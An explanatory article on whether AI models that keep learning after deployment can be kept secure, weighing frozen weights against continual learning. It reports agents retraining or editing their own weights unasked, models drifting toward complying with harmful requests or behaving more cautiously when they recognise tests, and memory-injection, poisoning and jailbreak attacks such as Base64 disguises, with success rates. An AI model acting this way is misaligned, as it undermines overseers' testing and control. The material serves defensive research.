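# Frozen weights and learning after deployment: can a model that keeps training be made secure?

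## How models are trained, frozen and served

Most AI models in public use, including the large language models behind ChatGPT and Claude, stop learning before release. A developer trains the model, then runs it for millions of people without changing its weights. In continual learning, training continues after release on data that arrives during use, with the aim of adding new abilities while keeping the old ones. Such a model could stay current and stop repeating its mistakes, but it would also train on whatever its users type, including text from hostile users.

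### The training step

A language model is a neural network, in effect a very long arithmetic formula. Its input is text in the form of tokens (words and word fragments), and its output is a probability for each token that might come next. The formula multiplies and adds using billions of stored numbers, the weights or parameters, which start out random. Training changes the weights to lower a measured error, the loss, or to raise a reward. For each weight the training software works out the gradient, meaning the rate at which the loss rises as that weight rises, and moves the weight the opposite way:

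new weights = old weights − step size × gradient

A model with a single weight of 3 might multiply its input by that weight, so for the input 2 it gives 6. If the right answer is 10 and the loss is the squared error, the loss is 16 and the gradient is −16. A step size of 0.05 moves the weight to 3.8, which changes the answer to 7.6 and reduces the loss to 5.76. Training a large model repeatedly updates all its weights at once in this way, using a vast body of text.

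Inference means running the model on an input to get an output. It uses the same multiplications that training uses to compute an output, but it doesn't update the weights.

Developers usually train a model, freeze its weights, evaluate it and then deploy it. Training begins with long pre-training on general text, followed by shorter rounds in which human ratings and other rewards shape how the model behaves. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, divides a model's life into a training stage and a deployment stage, and puts validation and testing before release. Anthropic, the company behind Claude, promises in *Model IDs and versioning* that the weights under a given model ID never change and that an updated version gets a new ID, so customers can build on a fixed set of weights.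 The promise doesn't cover the safety classifiers around the model or the code that picks each token from the model's probabilities. These can still change, which sometimes causes small differences in behaviour.

### Why developers keep training and serving apart

Memory is the plainest reason. At 16-bit precision a weight takes 2 bytes, and inference needs little else per weight. Training needs a good deal more, and Rajbhandari, Rasley and colleagues (2019), in *ZeRO*, counted the bytes for Adam, one of the most popular training algorithms. Adam keeps running averages of each weight's gradient and of its square, and uses them to scale the step. Per weight, the bill is:

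- 2 bytes for the 16-bit weight
- 2 bytes for its gradient
- 4 bytes for a 32-bit copy of the weight, because 16 bits are too coarse to register very small steps
- 4 bytes for the average gradient
- 4 bytes for the average squared gradient

Training therefore takes 16 bytes per weight in total, a convention that *Placement Semantics for Distributed Deep Learning* (2026) still uses. A model with 70 billion weights needs about 140 GB to serve and 1,120 GB to train. On chips with 80 GB of memory, serving takes two chips and leaves little memory spare, while training takes fourteen and leaves none.

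Both figures are incomplete. A server also holds a cache of intermediate results for each conversation, which grows with the length of the text. Training also has to store activations, the intermediate results used to compute gradients, and these can take more memory than everything else combined. For GPT-2, a 2019 model with 1.5 billion weights, Rajbhandari and colleagues put the weights at 3 GB, the full training state at 24 GB or more, and the activations at about 60 GB for a batch of 32 texts. Recomputing activations instead of storing them cut the 60 GB to about 8 GB but required a third more computation.

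A busy service runs the same model on many servers. While the weights stay fixed, any server can take any request, and one server can process requests from many users together because they are all multiplied by the same weights. Giving each user separate weights would remove that efficiency. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?*, an essay on recent designs for learning during use, lists this loss among the main obstacles to them. A single set of weights that learned from everyone would avoid the problem, but the servers would then have to exchange updates constantly to keep their copies from diverging.

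Fixed weights also make behaviour reproducible, apart from the randomness in how the software picks tokens. An engineer who gets a bug report can run the same model on the same input. A safety test from last month still applies to the weights in service today.

The remaining reason is statistical. In training, the gradient is averaged over a batch of examples, and its random error shrinks with the square root of the batch size, so a batch of 10,000 gives an estimate with about a hundredth of the random error of a single example. Developers can also filter the data before they train on it. Live messages arrive one at a time with no correct answer attached, so the system has to guess from the user's reaction whether its output was good. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, describe training a coding model on such reactions at the software company Cursor,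 and found the signal so noisy that they needed large batches to see progress. Batch size also matters for security, because a planted example determines the whole update in a batch of one but supplies only one of the terms in the average in a batch of 10,000.

### Catastrophic forgetting

Even with unlimited memory and clean data, a network that trains on new material tends to lose old abilities, often abruptly. *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks* (French, 1999) describes the standard illustration, a 1989 experiment by Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen. They trained a small network on the 17 single-digit sums that involve a one (1+1 to 9+1, and 1+2 to 1+9) until it got them all right, then trained it on the 17 sums that involve a two. Accuracy on the ones fell from 100% to 20% within five passes over the twos, to 1% after ten, and to zero after 15.

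Networks forget because all their knowledge sits in one shared set of weights. The gradient for 2+7 measures only the error on 2+7, so training reduces that error by changing weights that 1+7 also depends on. The update doesn't account for the damage because the old sums are no longer in the data. Networks of this kind forget far less when old and new items are mixed together, so developers adding knowledge to a model usually blend in old data, a practice called replay. French places forgetting within a wider tension between stability and plasticity, in which a system has to be open to new input without being disrupted by it.

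A language model shows the same tension, and the step size in the update rule largely controls it. *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2025) trained a model on a set of trivia facts, with all the weights free to change, and measured the effect on its other abilities. The question scores run from 0 to 1, and higher is better. The figure for the mathematics problems is a loss, so lower is better.

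| Step size | New trivia facts | Other factual questions | School mathematics (loss) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.000005 | 0.36 | 0.14 | 1.5 |
| 0.02 | 0.56 | 0.05 | 2.0 |
| 0.2 | 0.65 | 0.01 | 3.5 |
| 2 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 12 |

At the smallest step size, the model seems not to have learned or forgotten anything. At 0.2, it had learned the most but could answer almost none of the other questions, and at 2 it stopped working. These runs used the plain update rule. With a version of Adam, the model learned more but also forgot much more.

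Researchers have partial remedies. The same paper's method adds a large bank of memory weights and updates only a few of them at a time; it scored above 0.7 on the new facts and kept the mathematics loss under 1.5. An older approach, from *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks* (2016), estimates which weights matter most to the old task and penalises changes to them. *A Deafening Silence* (2026) traces much of the forgetting to the output weights of tokens that hardly occur in the new data. The Adam optimiser divides each step by a quantity that is tiny for such weights, so they can change a lot on very little evidence. Raising one small constant in that division, a one-line change, removed between 39% and 68% of the forgetting in seven of the eight settings tested, on models of up to 12 billion weights; the eighth setting was unstable.

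Researchers disagree about whether scale reduces forgetting. Bell, Quarantiello and colleagues (2025), in *The Future of Continual Learning in the Era of Foundation Models*, say that large pre-trained models are less prone to it. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (2025) collects studies with mixed results: one found a drop of about 2% on a broad knowledge test, another found a drop of about 10% that grew worse in larger models, and a third found that some models degraded sharply while others barely changed. One study in the collection concluded that further training had mostly changed which task the model inferred it was facing, and that the ability itself was still there. French reports similarly that in early work, networks that had apparently lost everything could sometimes, but not always, relearn it very quickly. Forgetting can happen without an attacker,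 and because its extent in a large model is uncertain, a developer learns how much was lost by testing after the update.

### How often the weights can change

Models range from frozen to continually learning. Near the frozen end, a developer releases a new version every few months. Two successive versions of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet are dated 20 June and 22 October 2024, and each stayed fixed under its own name. The gaps are long partly because full retraining is expensive. Bell and colleagues cite estimates of tens of millions of dollars for the largest models.

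Updates can come much faster if they start from the current weights. Cursor trains its model on recent use, tests the result, and can release a new version about every five hours.

An even faster schedule is to train within a single session. Developers would normally do this by freezing the main model and training an adapter, a small set of extra weights added to it, most commonly with low-rank adaptation (LoRA). A square block of weights 8,192 on a side holds about 67 million numbers. LoRA freezes the block and adds to it the product of two thin matrices, one 8,192 by 16 and the other 16 by 8,192, which together hold about 262,000 numbers, or 0.4% as many. Only those need gradients and Adam's running averages. For the 70-billion-weight model, an adapter in that proportion has 280 million weights and takes about 4.5 GB at 16 bytes each, plus activations, on top of the 140 GB already needed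 for serving. The provider can store the adapter, swap it for another user's, or delete it. Training an adapter can still cause forgetting. In the trivia experiment, a LoRA adapter trained at a step size of 0.2 scored 0.58 on the new facts, while the score on the other factual questions fell to 0.09.

Training is most frequent in test-time learning, where the model takes a training step on every input, or every chunk of one. The model in *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context* (2025) keeps training on the document it is reading by predicting each next token, which compresses the document into its weights. It is 2.7 times as fast as a standard model at 128,000 tokens. In Titans, a Google design, the main network stays frozen and only a small memory module learns, updating itself when an input produces a large error signal. According to *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?*, the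 largest published Titans experiment had 760 million weights, which is tiny by current standards.

Besides the speed of updates, security depends on how long a change lasts and who shares it. An adapter that is discarded when the session ends can harm only that session, while an update to the shared weights affects every user. Security also depends on how much time there is for testing. People can examine a new model when versions are months apart, but a model that updates on each input may answer with the altered weights before anyone can test them.

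### Text in place of weights

Chatbots already appear to learn from their users, mostly through text added to the context, which leaves the weights unchanged. The context is the text that the model processes to produce its next token, and it includes everything in the current conversation. Examples placed there can get a model to follow a pattern that was absent from its training data. Retrieval-augmented generation searches a store of documents and adds the relevant passages to the context. Saved notes work the same way. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*, an article for general readers, explains that what looks like Claude's memory of a user is text stored in a separate database.

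A bad saved note is easier to remove than the effects of a bad training step. An operator can read the note and delete it, which ends its influence on later conversations, although a hostile note can do harm across many sessions before then. A training step makes small changes to a great many weights, and later steps build on those changes, so there is no single item to read or delete. The dependable fix is to roll the model back to an earlier saved version, which also discards anything useful it has learned since.

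### Poisoning and backdoors

A poisoning attack plants data in the training stream to change the resulting model. Vassilev and colleagues use the word more broadly, to include direct tampering with the weights or the training process. The attacker may want to spoil the model for everyone or to change its output on a few chosen inputs. A backdoor is hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger. The taxonomy's example is an image classifier that works normally unless the picture contains a small square of white pixels, in which case it gives the label the attacker picked. Ordinary testing can easily miss this because the test images don't contain the square.

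Other attacks use crafted inputs and leave the weights unchanged. In an evasion attack on an image classifier, the attacker alters an image slightly so that the model mislabels it. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets around a language model's restrictions, and prompt injection places hostile instructions in text that the system combines with its operator's instructions. Freezing the weights doesn't protect a model from these attacks, which can do serious damage, but the next user still gets the same model because the weights haven't changed.

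Vassilev and colleagues classify attacks by what the attacker must control. In their survey of attacks on predictive systems, only backdoor poisoning requires control of both the training data, to plant a trigger, and the inputs at the time of use, to present it. An ordinary user of a frozen model controls only their own inputs. If the model trains on its own traffic, each message may also become a training example, so the same user gains some control over both. The earliest poisoning attacks they list, from 2006 and 2008, targeted systems of this kind: generators of signatures for detecting computer worms, and spam filters, which learn from mail that spammers send.

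## The case for keeping weights fixed after deployment

The surest way to stop hostile users from training a model is to keep its weights fixed after deployment. Most of the published argument for fixed weights rests on a second reason, which is that most of what a developer or a government institute knows about a model's safety comes from tests of one particular set of weights.

### The argument from the tested object

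*When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2026) makes the fullest case for fixed weights. In one of its examples, a government AI safety institute receives a model M from its developer, tests it, and reports on its abilities and risks before the developer releases it. The report is useful because the tested model and the released model are the same. If M keeps learning after release, users get versions that nobody has tested, first M′, then M″ and so on.

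Set out in steps, the argument is:

1. Test results, sign-offs and red-team reports (the findings of people who deliberately attack a model) describe how one exact set of weights behaves.
2. Changing the weights can change any of that behaviour, including the refusals that came from safety training.
3. Nobody can reliably tell from an update alone which behaviours it has changed, and full testing after every update costs too much.
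4. So once the weights change, the old evidence describes a model that is no longer in use, and no new evidence takes its place.

Test results apply, almost by definition, only to the set of weights that was tested. Freezing guarantees only that those weights are the ones in service. Testers can try only a limited number of prompts, so even a frozen model can behave in ways they did not expect.

There is more evidence for the claim that an update can damage safety training. The Oxford essay argues that safety training sits in the same weights as everything else, with nothing separately protecting it, so a model that can forget arithmetic can also forget to refuse requests. *What happens after we solve continual learning?* (Chan, 2025), a keynote at a conference on lifelong learning agents, cites evidence from fine-tuning, which is further training of a finished model on a smaller dataset.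 Fine-tuning on harmless, widely used datasets can weaken a model's safety training. In one case, a researcher trained OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b on a small collection of web text and turned it back into something like a "base" model, which only continues whatever text it receives. These cases show that safety training can disappear without any hostile data. But in each case somebody chose a dataset and trained on it in bulk, so they don't show how fast safety training would fade in a model learning from live traffic.

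Testing a model again after each update would restore the evidence, but Chan thinks current testing methods, and the reinforcement learning that shapes a model's behaviour before release, are too expensive to repeat that often. In one future she imagines, every Fortune 500 company runs its own model and updates it every minute, which makes 720,000 new versions a day.

Repeated testing can also make the tests less reliable. If a model trains on its test sessions, or on the feedback that follows them, it may adapt to the tests, so that its scores no longer reflect how it behaves elsewhere. Both Chan and the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative raise this problem. A tester could avoid its direct form by copying the weights and testing the copy with learning switched off. But this takes just as much work, and the live model will have changed again by the time the results arrive.

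Some checks still work after the weights change. Chan mentions classifiers that run alongside the model during use, and metamorphic testing, which checks for consistency without a list of right answers. The tester picks a change f to the input that shouldn't affect the output; if the model outputs y for x, it should also output y for f(x). For example, a self-driving car should obey traffic law the same way by day and by night, and a tester can check that even after the law has changed. According to Chan, nobody had yet applied these methods to continual learning, and she doubts they would be enough, since they aren't enough on their own for today's models.

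Small risks also add up over many updates. In a post on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, Westover, Khandelwal and the post's lead author argue that AI systems become more likely to be misaligned (to pursue aims their developers didn't intend) the more times someone modifies them. They compare random drift to a tiny extra term in the loss that rewards misalignment. They offer no measurements, but a simple calculation shows how the risk could accumulate. Suppose each update has a one-in-a-thousand chance of breaking some safety behaviour, independently of the others, and nobody repairs the damage. The behaviour then survives n updates with probability 0.999ⁿ. With four releases a year, its chance of surviving the year is 99.6%. With an update every five hours, a pace that Cursor can reach, there are 1,752 updates a year and the chance falls to 17%. The one-in-a-thousand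 figure is invented, and the assumption of no repairs is harsh, since developers do test and fix their models. But the two results differ only because of the number of updates.

### How a tested model could drift

An essay from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative describes a hypothetical coding assistant called CodeBot. Before release, testers find that it refuses to write malware, gives only limited help with exploiting known vulnerabilities, and writes secure code by default. CodeBot then learns from its users for six months, and the essay describes three ways the test results could stop being accurate.

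CodeBot could become better at exploiting vulnerabilities as security researchers discuss them with it for good professional reasons. Nobody would have intended this, but the finding that its abilities were limited would be out of date.

A model that keeps training could also gradually stop refusing harmful requests, even if no one attacks it. Users often push back when a model refuses to write malware, and many who say they need it for a security test are telling the truth. Suppose 98 in every 100 are. A model that learns from user satisfaction is then rewarded for complying. It learns correctly that most users who push back are honest, but it also gives malware to the two who are not.

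Finally, CodeBot could learn to recognise tests. Formal wording and systematic probing are common in red-team exercises and rare in ordinary work, so a model could learn to be more cautious when it encounters them. Testers would then see more cautious behaviour than ordinary users do.

The essay has no measurements for any of these, and its author expected continual learning at scale to be some way off for the most advanced models. The erosion of refusals seems the most plausible of the three, because it needs only an ordinary reward for pleasing users, and OpenAI had to withdraw a 2025 update to GPT-4o that had made the model flatter people. Test recognition requires more, because the model has to see enough tests and learn from them before behaving differently in tests earns more reward.

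A 2026 series of posts on LessWrong, a forum where AI safety researchers often publish, raises the same worry by looking at the order of training. Developers now do their safety training near the end, and no later training can undo it in the model they serve. The third post, *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?*, calls this a last-mover advantage, which continual learning would remove. Deployment would become another phase of training, one that rewards the model for doing well at whatever job a customer assigns. Developers can remove training tasks that reward bad conduct, but they don't choose their customers' tasks. The post compares this to human work, where people who bill by the hour can become less honest about their hours and people in sales often get better at manipulation. Its closest example from AI is an agent that researchers trained to help a simulated student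 with homework while avoiding obvious signs of AI writing. That is weak evidence about what a deployed model would become, though the incentive is realistic enough.

Developers would also lose some control over what the model knows. They can now filter hazardous material out of the pre-training data, but a model that keeps learning could acquire it from users. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* points out that an attacker could supply the material one item at a time. That is much harder to detect than an upload to a fine-tuning service, where the provider can screen the whole dataset at once.

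None of these authors asks for weights to stay fixed forever. The Oxford essay treats evaluating a model once and deploying it indefinitely as a temporary practice, and calls for better tools before it ends. Chan suggests that keeping a model's values intact through updates is closely tied to the problem of catastrophic forgetting, so the right solution to one might also solve the other. The LessWrong authors hope companies won't release agents whose weights can drift without limit. They think it plausible that companies would use such agents mostly in-house and release tested snapshots.

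The premises rule out serving users with untested weights, including weights changed by learning after deployment. A developer can still change the weights, test the result and release it as a new version, as developers already do every few months. A rule against any change is stronger than the argument requires, but it is the easiest rule to check.

### What a fixed file does for security

When a model's weights are fixed, an attack's effect on the model ends with the session. Someone who talks the model into misbehaving has to do it again in the next session, and no weight update spreads the misbehavior to other users.

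Fixed weights also allow an automatic check that the model in service is the one that passed the tests. A hash function turns a file of any size into a short number of fixed length, which is 256 bits for the commonly used SHA-256. Changing one weight out of 70 billion changes about half of those bits, and nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file with the same hash. Testers can include the file's hash in their report, and each server can recompute it before loading the weights. This takes minutes for a 140 GB file.

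A hash on its own doesn't establish who published it. An intruder who can replace the file may be able to replace the recorded hash too. Digital signatures deal with that. The developer generates a pair of keys, keeps the private one secret and publishes the public one. In RSA, one of the oldest schemes still in wide use, the public key consists of two numbers, n and e, and the private key is a third, d. Here "mod n" means the remainder after division by n:

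signature = hash^d mod n

hash = signature^e mod n

The signer uses the first line to make the signature, and anyone with the public key can use the second to check it. With toy values of n = 33, e = 3 and d = 7, a file whose hash is 5 gets the signature 14, because 5⁷ is 78,125, which leaves a remainder of 14 when divided by 33. To check it, a server computes 14³, which is 2,744, and divides by 33 to get a remainder of 5, the same as the hash. If someone has altered the file so that its hash is 6, the two numbers don't match and the server refuses to load it. Real schemes format the hash before signing and use values of n with more than 600 digits. To forge a signature, an attacker would in practice have to work out d by factoring n, and no known method can do that for numbers that large on today's computers.

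A valid signature proves that someone with the private key signed exactly this file, but it is no evidence that the file is safe. If an attacker planted a backdoor during training, the developer will sign the weights with the backdoor in them. A check at loading time also doesn't catch later changes in the server's memory, so a careful operator repeats the check. A remote customer sees only the model's answers. To know which weights produced them, the customer has to trust either the operator or special hardware that reports what software the server has loaded.

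An operator could also hash and sign every version of a learning model. But if the signing is automatic, the signature shows only that the training system produced the file, and the hash cannot be matched to a test report because none exists for that version.

### Memory that persists around frozen weights

A system with frozen weights can still carry information from one session to the next. Assistants save notes about their users, and agents (models that carry out tasks with software tools) keep records of past jobs. An attacker who gets a false entry into these notes or records can have a lasting effect on the model's behavior, even though the hash of its weights never changes. This is a serious objection to the claim that an attack ends with the session.

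*Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction* (Dong, Xu and colleagues, 2025) shows that an ordinary user can plant false records in an agent's memory just by asking questions. The attack, called MINJA, targets agents that save past queries, and the reasoning that answered them, in a store shared by all users. When a new query arrives, the agent retrieves the most similar records and uses them as examples. In the medical version, the attacker wants any question about patient A to return patient B's data. The attacker asks a normal question about A and adds a remark that A's data is now stored under B's number. The agent generates reasoning to match, and the system stores both. The attacker then repeats the question with a shorter remark each time, until the stored question looks normal and only the stored reasoning contains the false redirection. When a doctor later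 asks about A, the agent retrieves these records and follows their pattern. On average across three agents, which handled shopping, health records and general questions, the attacker got the false records into memory 98.2% of the time, and the records produced the intended wrong reasoning 76.8% of the time.

The attack succeeded much less often when the store already held genuine records. Sunil, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents*, repeated it on a health-record agent with 50 variants of the misleading remark. Starting from an empty memory, it succeeded 62% of the time with GPT-4o-mini and 53% with Llama-3.1-8B. When they first put six genuine records in the store, two of them about the targeted patient, the success rates fell to 6.67% and zero. With GPT-4o-mini, the agent mostly retrieved the genuine records instead of the false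 ones. Llama still received the false records but followed the correct pattern in the genuine ones. The experiment used a single pair of patients and two small, older models, so it is weak evidence about how well a busy hospital's store would resist the attack.

A more recent attack needs neither a shared store nor an account on the system. Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in Memory*, hid instructions in documents that a user might give an assistant to read, such as news articles, legal filings and code. The instructions were meant to make the assistant save a false memory about the user, which could go unused until a later conversation made it relevant. To find wording that worked across many documents, the researchers had one language model propose templates and another criticise the failures. They tested 700 pairings of a document with a false memory. The memory concerned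 the assistant's conversation in 500 pairings, for example a made-up preference, and its actions in the other 200, such as where to upload files.

The table gives success rates in per cent for assistants that write their own memories. The "used" columns count only cases where the system retrieved the false memory for a request on a related subject.

| Model | Stored (conversation) | Stored (actions) | Used (conversation) | Used (actions) |
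|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 99.8 | 91.5 | 54 | 79 |
| GPT-5.4 | 99.4 | 97.0 | 42 | 83 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 96.2 | 88.5 | 85 | 80 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 95.0 | 81.0 | 78 | 82 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.6 | 67.0 | 83 | 89 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64.2 | 6.5 | 69 | 60 |

An attack must succeed at storage, retrieval and use to do harm. For related requests, attacks succeeded at all three stages in 41% to 74% of the conversation tests, depending on the model, and in 3% to 66% of the action tests. For unrelated requests, they did so in at most 1% of the conversation tests and 5% of the action tests. Pulipaka and colleagues also tried some of their successful attacks by hand on the public ChatGPT and Claude websites, and planted the memory in 24 of 25 attempts on each.

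One defence, an automatically refined warning in the assistant's standing instructions, cut the storage of false conversational memories to 6.2% or less on every model. When the researchers tuned the attack against that warning, the rate rose back to 64.6% for Kimi K2.6 but stayed at zero for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. These models date from spring 2026 and several have successors, but the results are hard to reconcile with any general claim that an attacker's influence on a frozen model ends with the session.

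With frozen weights and text memory, what the model picks up after deployment stays in notes that an operator can delete. If the operator can't find the bad entry, emptying the memory restores the model that testers examined. By contrast, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative points out that nobody knows how to reliably remove a harmful pattern from the weights. Text memory also makes prevention easier. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* observes that a filter on text memory can examine what the system actually retained, whereas a filter on training data can examine only what the model was about to learn from.

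All this depends on someone checking the memories, and a reviewer can miss a false one if it is mundane. One example from Pulipaka and colleagues, "The user prefers Brand X drinks", looks like any other note. They found that poisoned memories worked best when they resembled useful background to the task. Reviewers are also most likely to approve such memories.

Long memories also weaken the argument that a frozen model is the same object that was tested, even if every word of the memory is legible. Testers examine a model before release with an empty memory store or an artificial one. After months of use, the same weights run alongside a large body of notes, each of which may depend on earlier ones, and *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* doubts that testers can build a realistic substitute in advance. The paper is cautiously optimistic that present methods will be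 enough for text memories and for updates that can change a model only by a limited amount. But text files are easier to copy than weights, so an agent that stores everything it learns in files could spread by copying them. Other designs store a network's internal activations as memory. Such a system could pass every check on its weights while holding state that people can't simply read, which gives up much of the advantage of freezing.

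### Freezing as an access rule

A neural network's weights are numbers in a file, and nothing in the network itself stops a person or program with permission to edit that file from changing them. In *Agentic Self-Modification in Open-Weights Systems*, a September 2026 study by the AI security company Irregular, coding agents doing routine maintenance could retrain and replace the model they ran on without being told to.

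Removing the training software may not be enough to keep a model's weights fixed. According to The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026), researchers at the University of Illinois and five other US universities gave an open 27-billion-weight model access to its own weights, with training tools switched off, and it edited some of them directly. The best edit raised its score on unseen mathematics problems from 57.2% to 63.8%. Three smaller versions made no edit or broke themselves, and the newspaper found no independent replication. The researchers describe the wall between training and inference as "a limit of our tools", and they want a person to approve every model that another model produces by editing weights.

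Much of computer security consists of access rules, and operators know how to enforce them. Pillar Security's *Agentic System Self-Modification*, an entry in the vendor's catalogue of risks, recommends write protection, integrity checks, version records and approval for every change to an agent's code or configuration. Operators can also protect the weights by signing them. If an agent overwrites the weight file but can't use the private key, the altered model fails the signature check the next time a server loads it. This protection fails if the same agent can also run the release script that signs new versions, or can switch the check off. An operator who wants frozen weights therefore has to give maintenance rights and signing rights to different parties.

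The original developer of an openly downloadable model cannot ensure that its weights stay fixed, because anyone who has the file can retrain it and serve the result. Later users can check the developer's signature, but it will show only that the file is no longer the original.

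## The case for learning after deployment as a defence

Fixed weights help attackers as well as testers. An attacker can probe a frozen model for months, and a trick that works today will still work tomorrow. In *A Research Agenda*, Goodfellow (2019), then at Google Brain, argued that a secure model therefore has to keep changing after deployment. The paper offers reasoning and toy examples but no experiments.

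### Repeating a known mistake

When developers report that a classifier is 98% accurate, they usually assume that its inputs are independent and identically distributed, meaning each is a fresh random draw from the same source. Most research on adversarial images drops the "identical" part. The attacker alters each image slightly, but the images still arrive at random. Goodfellow drops independence instead, since an attacker who has seen the model make a mistake can send the same input again.

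If a filter lets through 1 in every 1,000 harmful messages, an attacker who tries different ones at random needs 1,000 tries on average to get one through, and has a 63% chance of doing so within 1,000 tries (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰). If the filter never changes, that message will get through every time the attacker resends it. In 100,000 attempts the attacker succeeds about 99,000 times, though the filter's advertised error rate is 0.1%. If the filter instead learns to block each harmful message as soon as it gets through, the attacker has to find a new one for every success and succeeds about 100 times.

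For a classifier with an ordinary error rate r that receives m inputs from the attacker, the paper gives this formula:

error rate under attack = (m − 1/r) / m

An image classifier that is wrong 2% of the time makes its first mistake after about 50 images. An attacker allowed 10,000 attempts can then resubmit the misclassified image for the other 9,950, causing errors 99.5% of the time. Limiting the attacker to a 5% success rate would require an ordinary error rate of about 1 in 10,000. Goodfellow doubted that this was possible for many tasks, because even an ideal classifier gets some ambiguous inputs wrong.

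The usual defences don't help much here. Adversarial training, which adds altered images to the training set, makes it harder to induce new mistakes, but an attacker needs only one existing mistake. Classifiers with a mathematical guarantee against small alterations have the same weakness. If the defender adds randomness to the output, the attacker only has to keep records and repeat any input that the model gets wrong more than half the time. A model that can decline doubtful inputs makes fewer mistakes, which lengthens the attacker's search but doesn't change the formula.

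To show that a changing system can do better, Goodfellow describes a classifier that stores every input and refuses to answer if it receives the same one again. Replaying an input that fooled the classifier no longer works, so the attacker's success rate can't rise above r. Goodfellow admits that the scheme is impractical. It rejects legitimate repeats, such as when two people receive the same email and both query the spam filter, and an attacker can get around it by adding a little noise to each copy.

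The stored list doesn't involve the weights, so an operator could keep it in a database next to a frozen model. The example therefore supports the claim that the deployed system has to change, but not the stronger claim that its main model has to keep training. Training could add generalisation, because a filter that trains on one reported message may also block reworded versions, which a list of exact copies would miss.

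The benefit also depends on how fast the fix arrives. Suppose the attacker sends one message a second and the filter updates every five hours, as Cursor's coding model can. Of the 18,000 messages sent between updates, the attacker uses about 1,000 to find a mistake and the other 17,000 to repeat it, a success rate of 94%. With a limit of 100 messages a day, the search takes ten days on average, and the attacker can repeat the result about 20 times at most before the next update. Goodfellow recommends such limits, though an attacker with thousands of accounts could get around them.

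An attacker with a copy of the model can search for mistakes in private. One mistake is enough to defeat a fixed model, because the attacker can repeat it. If the classifier has the stored list, the attacker can still reach an error rate of 100% by collecting 10,000 different mistakes beforehand and presenting each of them once. Goodfellow hoped that a better design would update unpredictably enough to make an attacker's copy go out of date quickly, but the paper gives no method for this.

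How much this matters depends on the consequences of a failed attempt. An intruder who keeps returning to a guarded door with face recognition, wearing different patterned glasses each time, will probably get arrested. Someone trying to fool a detector of faked images can upload candidates from anonymous accounts until one passes. A public chatbot is closer to the image detector, but a jailbreaker wants a particular kind of answer, and random tries rarely produce a specific error when the output is a whole sentence. Goodfellow concedes that simple replay is weak in such cases. Jailbreakers do better than random tries because they search deliberately.

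Goodfellow also accepts much of the case for freezing. He writes in the paper that training updates often ruin a model, and that nobody could yet verify in advance that a training procedure would keep producing good models. He expected a changing model to need other protections, including a way to ask people for correct labels when something looks suspicious.

### How fixed detectors go out of date

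Operators routinely update spam filters, fraud detectors and malware scanners because attackers change their methods once a detector catches them. Filters for language models have the same problem. In *AdaptiveGuard*, Yang, Fu and colleagues (2025) tested LlamaGuard-8B, a well-known classifier that screens prompts before they reach a chatbot, on 100 harmful requests in plain English and on the same requests disguised in three ways that its training hadn't covered. It blocked 72% of the plain requests, but only 50% when a role-play scenario split the request into fragments, 20% when program code hid it, and 12% when it was in Base64, a standard encoding that turns text into a string of letters and digits.

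These disguises take little skill, and Base64 takes the least. The figures measure how much worse a fixed filter performs when attackers switch technique. They don't give a monthly rate of decay, which depends on how often new techniques appear.

A fixed detector can stay useful for longer if operators change the system around it. The fraud detectors in *Patching the Blind Spots* (2026) stay frozen while a language model reads diagnostics of their behaviour and proposes extra rules. The system tests these rules on data and uses the ones that pass to adjust the detector's score. Operators can remove the rules later. On one older production model, rules calibrated on one month of data made alerts more accurate for the next seven months, with the same share of fraud caught. The benefit varied a lot with the language model that proposed the rules, so the researchers pooled proposals from three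 models.

In another of their tests, further training made the fraud detector worse while the rules improved it. That test concerned selection bias, which occurs when the training data don't represent the cases the detector will be used on. Fraud data are prone to this because a bank that turns a customer away may never learn whether that customer was honest. Retraining on such data can make the detector repeat its old errors with more confidence.

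Models also go out of date without an attacker. *Streaming Virtual Metrology via Lightweight Adaptation under Temporal Distribution Shifts* (2026) deals with factory models that predict production measurements from equipment data. Their accuracy declines slowly as equipment ages, and maintenance or a process change can make them fail abruptly. The paper proposes two small adapters that keep updating. One adjusts the influence of the features that shift most, and the other corrects offsets in the prediction.

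*Streaming Failure Forecasting* (2026) gives a more direct comparison, using monitors that predict when a robot is about to fail. One monitor refits its final layer as results come in. In simulation, it ranked likely failures better than a fixed monitor in four of five sets of tests. On the main set, its advantage was statistically significant under the planned one-sided test but not under a stricter two-sided test. No single monitor was best everywhere. On recordings of real robots, where the task or the control model had changed without warning, the learning monitor beat the fixed one for every control model in the study.

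Updating a model can make it forget what it learned earlier, even when nobody is attacking it. *Slowing Down Forgetting in Continual Learning* (Janetzky, Schlagenhauf and colleagues, 2026) uses predictive-maintenance data from the engineering company Bosch. Manufacturers often can't keep their old data, because of its volume or rules on its use, so they can't mix it back in when they update a model. The paper's method reconstructs old examples from the trained weights and mixes those in instead. The paper reports large gains, which suggests that ordinary updates were making the model forget a good deal. A filter under attack has the same difficulty, since it must learn new attacks and still catch old ones.

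### Learning a jailbreak from one example

Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024), in *Rapid Response*, applied the idea of learning from each mistake to language models. They started from the fact that attackers had publicly broken even the strongest fixed defences within hours of release.

Their system leaves the main model unchanged and updates a separate guard, a classifier that reads each prompt before the main model does. When a later check of the main model's outputs finds a successful jailbreak, a language model makes 1,000 attempts at variations on it, in the same style but for other harmful requests. The guard then trains on these together with ordinary prompts. The researchers call this step proliferation.

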